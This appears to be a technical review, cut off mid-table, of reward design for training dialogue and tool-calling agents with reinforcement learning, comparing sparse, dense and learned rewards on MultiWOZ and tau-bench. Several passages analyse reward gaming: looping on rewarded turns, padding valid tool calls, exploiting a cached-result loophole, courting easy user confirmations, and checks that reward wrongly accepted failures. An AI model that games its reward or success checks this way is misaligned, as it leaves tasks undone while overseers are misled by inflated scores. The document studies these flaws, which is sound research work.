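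The classifier was right on only 70.6% of 1,000 simulated test conversations, giving successes an average score of 0.588 and failures 0.272. It could still be a better reward than an exact rule. If those two averages stayed fixed, an agent with success rate p would receive an average reward of 0.272 + 0.316p, which rises only if the agent succeeds more often. Errors unrelated to how a conversation failed make learning noisier but don't misrank agents. The partial-credit rule counts slots correctly but consistently gives too much reward to near misses.

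In practice, the averages shift because the agent changes. Part of the positive pool came from the agent before reinforcement learning, so a new and equally good way of handling a conversation could look unfamiliar and score low. The agent's successful conversations also served as negative examples. To counter this, Liu and Lane let simulated users give positive feedback on 10% or 20% of conversations and added those conversations to the positive pool, which raised the success rate further. They also found that training was less stable with the adversarial reward than with the other two, since the classifier kept changing while the agent learned from it.

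### Tuning the turn penalty

Developers want reasonably short conversations, so they can't just drop the turn penalty. Ultes and colleagues looked for the right balance between success and length on six search tasks: restaurants and hotels in Cambridge and San Francisco, televisions, and laptops. The simplest task, Cambridge restaurants, has 3 constraints and 9 facts a user can request, while laptops have 11 constraints and 21 facts. In earlier work, the group usually gave a reward of 20 for success and −1 per turn, whatever the task.

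Comparing different balances between task success and dialogue length normally requires training a separate agent for each balance. Ultes and colleagues instead trained one agent per task that could be tested at any balance. The agent used GP-SARSA, which estimates the value of an action from its results in similar situations. They added the weights on success and length to the description of each situation, and drew these weights at random for every training conversation. After 3,000 training conversations, they tested the agent at nine balances, with 300 conversations for each, and averaged the results over five random seeds. The same search with nine separate agents took them 9,000 training conversations per task.

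As the weight on success increased, the success rate rose and then levelled off. The researchers picked a weight by hand near the start of this plateau and converted it into a success reward, keeping the turn penalty at 1. Finally, they trained ordinary agents on the old and new rewards for 4,000 conversations. The last two columns below, which aren't in the paper, show the old reward (20 for success and −1 per turn) applied to both agents' average results.

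| Task | Tuned success reward | Success, old → tuned | Turns, old → tuned | Old reward earned by old agent | Old reward earned by tuned agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge restaurants | 14 | 88.8% → 86.2% | 6.4 → 6.3 | 11.4 | 10.9 |
| Cambridge hotels | 30 | 75.1% → 79.8% | 8.1 → 8.2 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| San Francisco restaurants | 47 | 62.4% → 65.7% | 8.5 → 9.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| San Francisco hotels | 30 | 66.7% → 69.4% | 8.0 → 8.0 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
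| Televisions | 30 | 75.7% → 80.5% | 7.4 → 7.4 | 7.7 | 8.7 |
| Laptops | 47 | 44.6% → 54.6% | 7.5 → 8.7 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

Success changed by between −2.6 and +10.0 points, with an average gain of 3.8, and Ultes and colleagues report that all six differences are statistically significant. (Their text and their results disagree about which San Francisco task got which reward. The table follows the results.)

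Performance on the Cambridge restaurants task got worse because the search for reward weights went wrong. The single agent's results suggested that success levelled off at a low weight, so the tuned reward for success fell to 14. When Ultes and colleagues trained a separate agent at each balance of weights, this was the only task where the curve looked clearly different from the single agent's. They suspect the cause was the kernel, the function that measures how similar two situations are, because it treated the effect of the weights as linear. They add that a minimum weight on success would easily have prevented the mistake. With a reward of 14, an extra question is worth asking only if it raises the chance of success by at least 7.1 percentage points, compared with 5 points for a reward of 20.

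The last two columns suggest that the old agents succeeded less often on the other tasks because the old reward was harder to learn from in 4,000 conversations, not because its larger penalty for questions favored agents with fewer successes. Even under the old reward, the tuned agents scored higher than the old agents on four tasks and tied them on San Francisco restaurants, so on those four tasks the old agents were not the best possible under the reward they were trained on. On Cambridge hotels, success rose by 4.7 points while conversations grew by a tenth of a turn, which gives a higher score under the old reward too.

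One possible reason is that a low success reward can make giving up the better choice for a weak agent. When success is worth 20, a 7.5-turn search for a laptop earns more than giving up only if it succeeds more than about 33% of the time. When success is worth 47, that threshold falls to about 14%. Laptops had the lowest success rate and the largest gain, which fits this explanation, but six tasks are too few to confirm it.

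Ultes and colleagues didn't train an oracle agent, so their results don't give a training gap. But the results show that reusing the same reward value across tasks can lower the success rate by as much as ten points.

### Plain success against credit for each turn

The 2022 experiment in *Jointly Reinforced User Simulator and Task-oriented Dialog System with Simplified Generative Architecture* included an oracle. The agent and the user simulator, both compact versions of GPT-2, first learned from MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,400 conversations between people on seven subjects, including hotels, trains and taxis. Reinforcement learning then trained the simulator for 100 rounds of 128 conversations with the agent fixed, and then the agent for another 100 rounds with the simulator fixed.

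The agents trained on the three rewards described earlier had these success rates on 1,000 user goals:

| Reward | Success |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 83.0% |
| 1 on every turn of a successful conversation | 92.9% |
| Turn-by-turn credit | 91.6% |
| Turn-by-turn credit, rescaled to between 0 and 1 | 86.4% |

The training gap is 1.3 points for the original turn-by-turn reward and 6.5 points for the rescaled one. With 1,000 conversations per agent, the 1.3-point gap is about one standard error, so it is consistent with no gap. The paper reports no significance test or repeated runs for this comparison.

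The larger gap is harder to dismiss as noise, but it may come from the rescaling. The rescaled version used the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Ignoring the part of the reward for completed tasks, the reward for a repetition changes from −0.5 to 0.38 and the reward for a request from 0.1 to 0.52. The difference between them shrinks from 0.6 to 0.15, and the penalty for repetition becomes a reward. The paper's update formula doesn't subtract an expected reward, so after rescaling even a repetition becomes more likely. The plain success reward has the same range but takes the values 0 and 1.

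The oracle also had an unusual advantage here, because each turn's update depended only on that turn's reward and the success reward went to every turn. A useful early question therefore received full credit for the eventual success, whereas the turn-by-turn reward gave it credit for little more than being a request.

Almost all of the improvement depends on pairing the agent with a simulator that reinforcement learning had also changed. The 92.9% success rate comes from conversations with that simulator. With the original simulator, which had learned only by imitation, the same agent succeeded in 84.1% of conversations, up from 83.0% before reinforcement learning. If each reward also shaped its own simulator, as the procedure suggests, the four rows of the table differ in their simulators as well as their agents. On recorded conversations, which involve no simulator, the final agent's success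 rate was 74.0%, up from 71.5%.

### Rewards learned from human conversations

Takanobu, Zhu and Huang (2019), in *Guided Dialog Policy Learning*, argue that hand-written rewards can't handle tasks that span several subjects, and propose learning the reward from MultiWOZ instead. Their method, GDPL, trains a network to give high scores to combinations of conversation state and agent action that come from human conversations, and low scores to those from the agent's conversations. The agent and the scoring network learn in alternation, as in Liu and Lane's adversarial method, but GDPL scores every turn and needs no success labels.

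Takanobu and colleagues compared GDPL with an agent trained on a hand-written reward of 80 for success, −40 for failure and −1 per turn. Both agents used the same policy network, started with imitation, and then trained with PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. With a rule-based simulator, GDPL succeeded in 86.5% of conversations and the other agent in 59.1%. Paid workers also read pairs of simulated conversations for 100 user goals. On task success, the majority preferred GDPL's conversation for 59 goals and the other agent's for 10.

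The gain nearly vanished when a neural network trained on data played the user, with GDPL reaching 19.7% and the hand-written reward 18.3%. Takanobu and colleagues blame this simulator, which sometimes gave unreasonable replies. They also tested Liu and Lane's adversarial reward, which beat the hand-written reward by 2.1 points with the rule-based simulator but trailed it by 1.9 points with the neural one. Its advantage in the restaurant experiment therefore doesn't carry over reliably.

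Takanobu and colleagues attribute GDPL's success to feedback on every turn. They also tested a variant that added up the scores and gave the agent the total at the end of the conversation. It succeeded 76.4% of the time, 10.1 percentage points below the full method but 17.3 above the hand-written reward, so timing accounts for the smaller part of the gain in this comparison. The total still varies among failed conversations, while the hand-written reward is the same for all failures of equal length.

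Li and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2020 with five runs per agent, and added agents that learned only by imitation. The last column below shows the result of applying the hand-written formula to each agent's average success rate and dialogue length, and isn't in their paper.

| Training | Success | Turns | Hand-written reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, plain network | 57.2% | 12.7 | 16.0 |
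| Imitation, then hand-written reward | 57.4% | 15.6 | 13.3 |
| Imitation, then GDPL | 81.7% | 7.8 | 50.2 |
| Imitation, improved network | 86.3% | 9.3 | 54.2 |

Training on the hand-written reward did not change the success rate achieved by imitation learning. It also made conversations longer, even though the reward penalised every turn, so the agent trained to maximise this reward apparently received less of it than the agent trained by imitation alone. GDPL received almost four times as much.

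GDPL's 24-point lead is therefore strong evidence that a reward at the end of the conversation is hard to learn from in a large task, but it does little to show that the designed reward favoured the wrong behaviour. The hand-written formula correctly ranks the GDPL agent far above the agent trained on it. The formula is also close to an oracle, because its turn penalty is so small next to the reward for success. An agent trained on 1 for success and 0 for failure would have received feedback just as rarely. Neither paper includes such an agent, but its success rate might well have been similar.

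The improved network in the last row of the table was trained by imitation alone and did better than GDPL. It gives each of the 166 possible actions its own output layer. The large benefit from a learned reward appeared in an agent with a weak starting policy, so it may be smaller in an agent that starts with a stronger one.

Learned rewards also need enough conversations to learn from. With 10% of the MultiWOZ data, Li and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with GDPL reduced the success rate from 31.7% after imitation learning to 21.2%. With 40% of the data it raised the rate from 59.0% to 68.0%, and with 70% from 53.6% to 73.3%. A designer who has few example conversations can still write a reward rule by hand.

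### What the adversarial part contributes

Shimoyama, Morimura and colleagues (2023), in *Why Guided Dialog Policy Learning performs well?*, traced part of GDPL's advantage to the fact that it stops the agent from repeating itself. They define a loop as a conversation in which the same state and action occur more than once. If the scoring network learned only to give high scores to what people do, every human-like turn would earn a positive reward, and an agent could collect more by repeating one such turn until the conversation reached its limit. Adversarial training prevents this because a looping agent produces the repeated turn far more often than people do, so the network learns to give it a very low score.

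They tested this with a rule-based simulator and five random seeds. Loops became more common during training without the adversarial part and rarer with it. Takanobu and colleagues also print an example of a loop from the agent with the hand-written reward. When the user asks which area a hotel is in, the agent gives the hotel's name. It does so again each time the user repeats the question, so the turn penalty evidently hadn't taught it to stop.

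Shimoyama and colleagues then replaced the adversarial part with a rule. They learned a reward from human conversations once, before training the agent, and deducted 30,000 points whenever the agent repeated a state and action. This agent succeeded more often than GDPL. The best reward in their comparison was therefore partly designed, and the designed part did what had seemed to require adversarial training. They didn't test how much the rule would improve an ordinary success reward, so it's unclear how much of the learned part was needed.

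Their runs also showed a weakness in training the agent and its reward together. GDPL's success rate fell after the tenth of 50 rounds because the agent increasingly told users that nothing was available. The simulator ends the conversation as soon as it receives this message, leaving requests unanswered and bookings unmade. Shimoyama and colleagues describe this as mode collapse, in which a model falls back on a few of the behaviours in its data. When they removed conversations containing the message from the human examples, the decline disappeared. *Guided Dialogue Policy Learning without Adversarial Learning in the Loop* (2020) had already warned of mode collapse and proposed a similar separation, in which the reward is learned first, with an auxiliary program producing the artificial conversations, and the agent is trained only afterwards.

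### Rewards learned from ranked conversations

Rewarding an agent for copying people limits what it can learn, since people also make mistakes. Takanobu and colleagues found that only 75.0% of the human conversations in their test set succeeded by the automatic success measure, partly, it seems, because users forgot to ask for things on their task sheets. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2023) therefore learned rewards from rankings in *Fantastic Rewards and How to Tame Them*. They took several MultiWOZ conversations at a time, ordered them by an automatic score, and trained a network to reward each turn so that the conversations' total rewards reproduced that order. Ranking three or five conversations at once generally worked better than ranking pairs.

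The agent learned from recorded conversations, with no simulator. The basic version imitated recorded replies, giving more weight to those with a high reward from the network. With a reward of 1 for every reply, this would be the same as MinTL, an existing imitation method, so MinTL serves as a control without a reward. MinTL succeeded on 74.9% of test conversations, and the version with a reward learned from three conversations at a time succeeded on 84.3%, averaged over five seeds. CASPI, an earlier method that learns from pairs of conversations, reached 82.8%.

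These comparisons show that a learned reward helped, but the main results include no version of the same agent trained on a hand-written reward. The closest comparison is GPT-Critic, which scored 76.6%. Feng and colleagues cite it as an example of a sparse, hand-written success reward, but it was built separately and differs in much more than its reward.

In the best-scoring version, the success rate ranged from 82.2% to 87.5% across the five seeds, with the same agent, data and reward. Other agents may vary more or less, but this spread makes it risky to read much into differences of one to three points between single runs, such as the 1.3 points between plain success and turn-by-turn credit in the 2022 experiment.

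The learned reward also depends on a hand-designed formula, because the ranking it learns from came from the Combined Score. This score adds half the rate of correct offers, half the success rate, and BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the recorded reply, so one point of BLEU counts as much as two points of success. That weighting is enough to reverse the order of two agents in the results of Feng and colleagues. One version succeeded in 84.3% of conversations and made a correct offer in 92.8%. Another was lower on both, at 83.4% and 91.5%, but its BLEU was 1.2 points higher, which gave it a Combined Score of 106.4 against 106.3. The margin is tiny, and the rates are averages over five seeds, so the two agents may be equally good. But the network learns to reproduce whatever order the formula produces, even where closer wording makes up for an uncompleted task.

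## Training experiments with language-model agents that use tools

In newer experiments, the agent is a large language model that writes its own replies and uses tool calls to look up and change records. A tool call is a structured request to a program, such as an instruction to cancel a particular reservation. To give such an agent partial credit, designers usually score its tool calls, whereas earlier designers scored slots.

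In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained two models on the airline tasks of *τ-bench*. In one of their examples, a user keeps telling the agent how lenient it is while asking it to cancel two reservations and change a third. The agent has read-only tools to fetch a customer's details, a reservation or a list of flights, and state-changing tools to book, cancel or update a reservation, send a certificate or transfer the customer to a human. For each task, the benchmark stores the tool calls a correct agent would make.

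Their first dense reward scored every turn. An expected call earned 1.0 if all its arguments were right and between 0.5 and 0.99 if only some were. Any other lookup earned 0.3, any other change to a record earned 0.1, and a turn with only a message earned 0. An error reduced the reward by 0.1 and a duplicate call reduced it by 0.2.

In the example, the trained agent fetched the customer's details and three reservations, then cancelled the right reservation and searched for the right flight. Only the last two calls were on the expected list, so its calls earn 4 × 0.3 + 2 × 1.0 = 3.2 points. Before training, the same model had tried to cancel the wrong reservation and searched between the wrong cities. An attempt with the same four lookups and those two mistakes would earn at least 4 × 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 1.6 points, half the score of the successful attempt, including 0.1 for cancelling the wrong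 reservation.

### Scoring each attempt against the others

Every system in this section trains with some form of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The agent attempts the same task several times, choosing its words partly at random, so the attempts differ. Each attempt then gets an advantage, which compares its reward $R_i$ with the rewards of all n attempts in the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_n)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_n)} .$$

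A positive advantage makes everything the agent wrote in that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose a task has two expected tool calls and the agent tries it four times. It gets both calls right and succeeds in one attempt, gets only one call right in another, and gets neither right in the other two. The table compares an outcome-only reward, 1 for success and 0 for failure, with a reward of half a point per correct call.

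| Attempt | Outcome-only reward | Advantage | Half a point per call | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both calls right | 1 | +1.50 | 1 | +1.31 |
| One call right | 0 | −0.50 | 0.5 | +0.26 |
| Neither right | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.78 |
| Neither right | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.78 |

Partial credit gives the attempt with one correct call a positive advantage even though the attempt failed, so training also makes its wrong call more likely. The same happens with near misses under Liu and Lane's partial-credit rule.

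Partial credit helps when every attempt fails. If the successful attempt in the table had got neither call right, all four outcome rewards would be 0, so all four advantages would also be 0 and the agent would learn nothing. With half a point per call, the attempt with one correct call would get an advantage of +1.50. The successful attempt got the same advantage under the outcome-only reward, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between half a point and a whole one.

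How often an outcome-only reward is uninformative depends on the agent's success rate. If the agent succeeds with probability p, a group of four attempts provides no learning signal with probability p⁴ + (1 − p)⁴, the chance that all four succeed or all four fail. For the beginner agent that succeeds once in 412 conversations, this is 99% of groups. The larger model of Modecrua and colleagues passed about 56% of its training attempts, which gives 14% if all tasks are equally hard and more if they aren't. The usual argument for partial credit is therefore much weaker for a pre-trained language model than for an agent trained from scratch.

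To use rewards for single turns, Modecrua and colleagues adopted a variant called MT-GRPO. It compares each turn's reward with the rewards at the same turn number in the other attempts, which gives a turn advantage $A^I$. The total for turn k adds up the turn advantages from there to the end of the conversation, K turns in all, and then adds the advantage for the outcome, $A^O$:

$$A_{i,k} = \sum_{l=k}^{K-1} A^I_{i,l} + A^O_i .$$

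Suppose that in the fifth turn, three attempts look something up and earn 0.3 each, while the fourth asks the user a question and earns 0. The lookups get a turn advantage of +0.5 and the question gets −1.5. A reward of 0.03 per lookup would produce the same advantages. A designer who picks a small value to encourage lookups slightly may therefore strongly discourage questions at some points in the conversation.

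### The airline experiment

The two models were Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30.5 billion parameters with about 3 billion active at a time, and Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion. Each agent attempted every training task four times, with the language model DeepSeek-V3 simulating the user. Modecrua and colleagues then tested the agents four times on each of 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to *τ-bench*, with GPT-4.1 simulating the user. A conversation passed if it left the database in the correct final state.

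| Model | Training reward | Learning rate | Steps | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30B | None | – | 0 | 58.0% |
| 30B | Outcome only, plain GRPO | Not given | 480 | 54.0% |
| 30B | Outcome only, MT-GRPO | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 60 | 68.0% |
| 30B | First dense reward | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 187 | 54.0% |
| 30B | First dense reward, new advantage formula | Not given | 251 | 56.5% |
| 30B | Recalibrated dense reward | Not given | Not given | 69.5% |
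| 4B | None | – | 0 | 63.8% |
| 4B | Outcome only, MT-GRPO | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 60 | 64.6% |
| 4B | First dense reward | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 116 | 57.3% |
| 4B | Recalibrated dense reward | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 180 | 59.1–66.7% |
| 4B | Recalibrated dense reward | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 60 | 62.0% |
| 4B | Recalibrated, with better call matching and a new prompt | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 430 | 68.0% |

At face value, the training gap for the first dense reward is 14 points for the 30B model and 7.3 points for the 4B model. Both agents were also worse after reinforcement learning than before it.

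### Why lookups deserved no credit

To find out what had gone wrong, Modecrua and colleagues sorted the turns of 5,952 training attempts by the kind of call and compared the passing attempts with the failing ones.

| Kind of turn | Passing | Failing | First reward | Recalibrated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected call, all arguments right | 68.4% | 1.3% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Expected call, some arguments right | 54.2% | 45.8% | 0.5–0.99 | 0.5 or more |
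| Other lookup | 50.1% | 50.0% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Other change to a record | 1.0% | 2.6% | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Error | 12.0% | 88.0% | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The paper describes the percentages as frequencies in passing and failing attempts. But three of the rows each add up to about 100%, so they may show how each kind of turn divides between the two. On either reading, a lookup barely predicts whether the attempt will pass.

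Lookups are still useful, because an agent has to find the right reservation before cancelling it. But failing agents also look things up, so a reward for lookups can't steer the agent towards success. It can only encourage more lookups or add noise.

From this analysis, the researchers developed a procedure called iterative reward calibration:

1. Collect a batch of attempts with the current agent and assign each turn to a kind.
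2. For each kind, calculate the correlation between its presence in an attempt and success.
3. If the correlation is close to zero, set the reward for that kind to 0. Otherwise, make the reward proportional to the correlation.
4. Calculate the resulting advantages and check that each kind of turn is encouraged or discouraged as intended.
5. Repeat until the signs are right and the rewards correlate well enough with success.

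They needed two or three rounds. The repetition matters because the correlations describe one version of the agent and shift as it learns.

The final values don't follow step 3 closely. Errors differ most between passing and failing attempts but carry a penalty of only 0.1, while a partly correct call earns at least 0.5 even though such calls differ much less. The designer used the procedure as a guide but still chose the numbers by hand. The recalibrated reward also keeps some of the old partial-credit problem, since a booking with two of three arguments right still earns 0.83 points and can leave the customer on the wrong flight.

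Modecrua and colleagues also improved the comparison between the agent's calls and the expected ones, so that, for example, "123" and 123 count as the same argument. They then replaced the MT-GRPO formula with one that discounts later rewards by 0.9 per turn and adds only 0.3 of the outcome advantage. They did this because a lookup's own advantage averaged only +0.05 while a failed outcome contributed about −0.87, so training discouraged lookups that the designer had meant to encourage.

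This explanation is not fully convincing. An outcome-only reward also discourages every lookup in a failed attempt and encourages every lookup in a successful one. If lookups are equally common in both, the two effects should roughly cancel. The new formula also made little difference without recalibration. The 30B agent with the first dense reward went from 54.0% to 56.5%, still below its starting point.

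### How much of the 14 points comes from the reward

The outcome-only agent behind the 14-point gap was also trained with three times the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update. Modecrua and colleagues attribute 70% of the gap to this difference, 25% to dense rewards spreading the updates over uninformative turns, and 5% to advantages with the wrong sign. The last two causes concern the design of the reward and together account for 4.2 points. The researchers describe no training run that isolates any of these causes, so the percentages are estimates.

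A difference of 4.2 points is too small for this test to detect. With 200 independent conversations per agent, the standard error of the difference between 68% and 54% is 4.8 points. The full 14-point gap is 2.9 standard errors, but the 4.2 points left for reward design to explain are less than one standard error.

The 200 conversations aren't independent, however, because each task appears four times. The 68% agent passed all four runs on 44% of the tasks, compared with the 21% (0.68⁴) expected if every task were equally hard, so some tasks are evidently much easier than others. The 4.8-point error is therefore, if anything, too high for comparing the agents on these particular 50 tasks. The error is larger for airline tasks in general, and would reach 9.7 points if the four runs of a task always agreed and the two agents' results were unrelated.

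None of this includes the variation between training runs, which the results suggest is large. If individual turns earn no reward, every turn advantage in the MT-GRPO formula is 0 and the formula reduces to plain GRPO. The two outcome-only runs of the 30B model should therefore have used the same reward and advantages. One passed 54% of conversations after 480 steps and the other 68% after 60. Differences in training settings and chance could thus produce a 14-point gap even when the reward is the same.

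Another possible explanation is that the 68% agent also received some reward for expected calls, in which case it wasn't trained on an oracle reward. The paper's analysis of the sparse reward describes updates that concentrate on turns where attempts differ in an expected call. A pure outcome reward can't do that, because it gives every turn of an attempt the same advantage.

The 4B agents had more similar learning rates, but the outcome-only agent was scored at a more favourable point in training. Its 64.6% comes from step 60, and its performance fell significantly after step 70. The agent with the first dense reward trained for 116 steps. The 7.3-point difference is about 1.5 standard errors, assuming 200 conversations per agent. However, several of the 4B pass rates aren't multiples of half a point, so they can't come from exactly 200 conversations.

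The paper's best-matched comparison is between two 4B agents trained for 60 steps with the same learning rate and the same penalty for drifting from the original model. The outcome-only agent passed 64.6% and the agent with the recalibrated dense reward passed 62.0%, a gap of 2.6 points, or about half a standard error. For the 30B model, the agent with the recalibrated reward scored 1.5 points higher than the outcome-only agent, a difference of three conversations out of 200. Recalibration may have repaired a harmful reward, but these results don't show that it improved on the plain success label.

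Modecrua and colleagues state that the training and test tasks don't overlap, but they don't show a comparison of the two sets. Overlap is worth checking for because τ-bench and τ²-bench share the airline domain. Any overlap could inflate the pass rates of all the trained agents, though it would affect the differences between them less.

They also present their results, incorrectly, as the first published from reinforcement learning on *τ-bench*. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already trained agents on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from the benchmark and reported the results in *MUA-RL*.

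### Simple and composite rewards in other systems

*MUA-RL* rewarded agents only for the outcome. Zhao, Wang and colleagues argue that complicated rewards discourage an agent from trying things out, and that an agent can exploit credit for well-formed tool calls. They first trained models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on about 2,000 example conversations, then applied GRPO with eight attempts per task and GPT-4o as the user. Reinforcement learning raised the 32B model's success rate on τ²-bench from 58.2% to 67.3% in retail and from 31.1% to 45.4% in airline. In telecom, which wasn't part of the reinforcement learning, it rose from 19.3% to 28.3%.

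These results show that an outcome-only reward can work for a pre-trained model, but the paper includes no agent trained on a dense reward for comparison. The reward also differs from the benchmark's success label. *τ-bench* requires the agent to leave the database in the correct final state and, for some tasks, to tell the user certain facts. Zhao, Wang and colleagues dropped the second requirement during training because they found that it made correct tool use harder to learn. An agent could therefore earn full reward for changing an order correctly without answering the user's question about stock. They give no figures for the effect of this choice.

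*PARL-MT* (Chai, Cao and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, rewards each action for following the output format, making a valid call and completing the task, and deducts a small amount to encourage brevity. If the points for format and validity together exceed the deduction, every additional valid call raises the total reward, even if it does nothing for the user.

The main idea was to have the agent summarise its progress before each action. On *τ-bench*, this raised the average success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model to 23.9%, compared with 19.0% for ordinary multi-turn GRPO. Both agents trained on the same composite reward, so the comparison measures the value of the summaries, not the reward. Across 50 conversations, the trained agent averaged 23.3 steps, compared with 27.1 for direct inference without the method, so there was no obvious sign of padding.

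*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), from a team at Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a more careful use of partial credit in training Agents-A1, an agent with 35 billion parameters. When training a version specialised in tool use, the team gave each attempt an outcome reward and a process score, which is the share of checklist items the attempt satisfied. For failed attempts only, the team compared process scores within that group and added half the resulting advantage to the outcome advantage.

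In the earlier example with four attempts, the success keeps its advantage of +1.50. The attempt with one correct call gets +0.08, down from +0.26 under ordinary partial credit, and the other two get −0.79. The agent thus learns which failures came closer, but the near miss is hardly reinforced. If all four attempts had failed, the near miss would get +0.75, half as much as under ordinary partial credit.

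It is unclear from the results how well this works. The average score on τ²-bench rose from 32.5% to 82.5%, but that gain includes the effect of a round of supervised training on example conversations. The team also measured the original model at 32.5%, while its official score is 81.2%. Measured from the official score, the total gain from all the training was 1.3 points.

In *CacheRL*, Islam, Thakur and colleagues (2026) compared several rewards for an agent that answers a request through a chain of tool calls. To avoid the cost of running real tools, they replayed stored results. About half of the agent's calls matched a stored call exactly. For the rest, the agent received the result of a similar call or of any call to the same tool. The reward combined GPT-5's grade for the final answer with a process score for features such as valid tool names and non-empty answers. The grade counted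 less when the match was worse, so that the agent wouldn't lose points for a wrong result it couldn't have avoided.

A pure outcome reward did 5% worse, which Islam and colleagues attribute to the 29% of groups in which every advantage was zero. A reward for reproducing the recorded sequence of calls did 8% worse because it penalised valid alternatives. But they measured both differences with their own validation reward, which includes the process score, so an agent trained without that score would be expected to do worse even if it completed as many tasks. Both differences are also larger than the whole gain from reinforcement learning, which raised the validation reward by 3%, from 0.756 to 0.779.

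Their reward also has a loophole. Process scores averaged 0.94 and answer grades only 0.34, so shifting weight away from the answer raises the total. Attempts in which every call had an exact match in the stored results averaged 0.63, while those that fell back on an arbitrary result averaged 0.81. An agent could therefore raise its reward by making calls that the stored results don't cover. The number of calls per attempt stayed steady during training, but the agent could still have changed which calls it made.

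### Dense rewards that helped

In *StateAlign*, Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) compare a binary and a graded reward more cleanly. They built about 30,000 training situations in which the right move might be to call a tool, ask the user for a missing value, look the value up, decline the request or stop. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these situations with a binary reward scored 51.9% on the multi-turn part of BFCL v4, a test of tool calling. Trained instead with the graded reward from ToolRL, an earlier system, the model scored 53.0%. The standard deviations over repeated evaluations were 0.5 and 0.6 points.

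The graded reward was slightly better on this test, and the two rewards were within half a point of each other on two other tests of tool use. The training situations mattered more than the choice of reward. Agents trained on the constructed situations scored higher than agents trained on the original data, by 4.7 points with the binary reward and 4.1 with the graded one, although the original data may not have been the same in both comparisons.

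Lu and colleagues also found that rewarding outcomes alone made models more likely to behave as if they had a tool when none was available. The rate of this behavior rose from 59.8% to 62.2% for the 8B model, even as its BFCL accuracy rose from 45.5% to 53.0%. The rate also rose from 49.9% to 54.7% for the 4B model and from 53.9% to 56.9% for the 14B model.

To fix this, they added a training signal for each token, the small unit of text that a model generates. For each situation, they prepared a counterpart that differed in one respect, such as whether the user had given a phone number. The original model, kept fixed, estimated how well each token fitted the two situations, and training favoured tokens that fitted the real situation better than the counterpart. An agent that reasons as if it already had the phone number therefore loses credit at that point, even if it later asks for the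 number and succeeds. With this signal, the rate of imagined tool use fell to 44.1%, 56.1% and 45.0% for the 4B, 8B and 14B models. BFCL accuracy rose for all three, by 2.2 points for the 8B model.

The strongest evidence for dense credit comes from *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which uses the simulated user's next reaction as a reward. The simulator labels each reply with the strategy behind it, and the agent never sees these labels. If the user confirms something, closes the conversation or supplies information the agent asked for, the agent's preceding actions get +1. If the user asks for clarification, challenges a proposal or changes their mind, those actions get −1. A vague reply counts as 0. Training compares these values with those at the same point in the other attempts and adds the result, weighted by 0.5, to the outcome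 advantage.

Zhao, Wen and colleagues trained the comparison agents on the outcome alone, with the same starting model, simulator, data and training settings. They trained three agents for each model size and reward, and tested them on nine sets of tasks from *τ-bench* and its successors.

| Model | Tasks | Outcome only | With user reactions | Training gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | All nine sets | 34.7% | 40.6% | −5.9 points |
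| 8B | Without the two telecom sets | 35.9% | 38.6% | −2.7 points |
| 14B | All nine sets | 42.5% | 52.7% | −10.2 points |
| 14B | Without the two telecom sets | 43.7% | 44.0% | −0.4 points |

The rows without telecom are averages of the published results for the other seven sets. The gaps use unrounded rates.

The training gap is negative here, meaning that an agent with a partly hand-written reward succeeded more often than one trained on the success label. The averages over all nine sets had a standard deviation of at most about 1.5 points between training runs, and the agents with user reactions did better in every matched pair. These repeated runs are much stronger evidence than a single run per reward.

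Almost all of the 14B model's gain comes from telecom, where its success rate rose from 26.3% to 83.6% on one set and from 50.6% to 82.7% on the other. Its average didn't improve on the six airline and retail sets, which cover the domains used in its reinforcement learning. Telecom users carry out some of the steps on their own devices with the agent's guidance, which may make their reactions especially informative. In a single set of runs with the 8B model, assigning the positive and negative values at random removed the gain, as did moving each reaction by one turn. The benefit therefore seems to depend on what users' reactions indicate about the agent's preceding actions, not just on having a denser signal.

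Zhao, Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this reward is not potential-based shaping, so it can change which policy is best. An agent might learn to ask easy questions that users are sure to confirm. The low weight on reactions reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The method also relies on a simulator that labels its own intentions. To use the method with real customers, a developer would have to infer those labels from what the customers write.

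## Audits of the success scores themselves

Using the evaluation label as the training reward closes the training gap by definition. But the label can still be wrong about individual conversations, because a program assigns it by comparing each conversation with a stored goal or result. The agent then learns from the label's errors too, and measuring the training gap can't reveal them.

A success check can accept a conversation that really failed or reject one that really succeeded. Let s be the true success rate, a the share of real successes that the check accepts, and w the share of real failures that it wrongly accepts. Then

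$$\text{measured success} = s\,a + (1-s)\,w .$$

Suppose an agent really succeeds in 60 of 100 conversations, and the check accepts 95% of successes and 10% of failures. Measured success is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.61, or 61%. This is only one percentage point above the true rate, even though the check rejected three successes and accepted four failures.

### How training changes the errors

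If a and w stayed fixed, with a larger than w, these errors would do little harm, because the measured rate would rise only when the true rate rose. But training changes both shares, because a wrongly accepted failure earns the same reward as an accepted real success. Training makes both kinds of conversation more likely and rejected conversations less likely.

Suppose each round of training doubles the weight of accepted conversations relative to rejected ones, starting from the 100 conversations above.

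| | Before training | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
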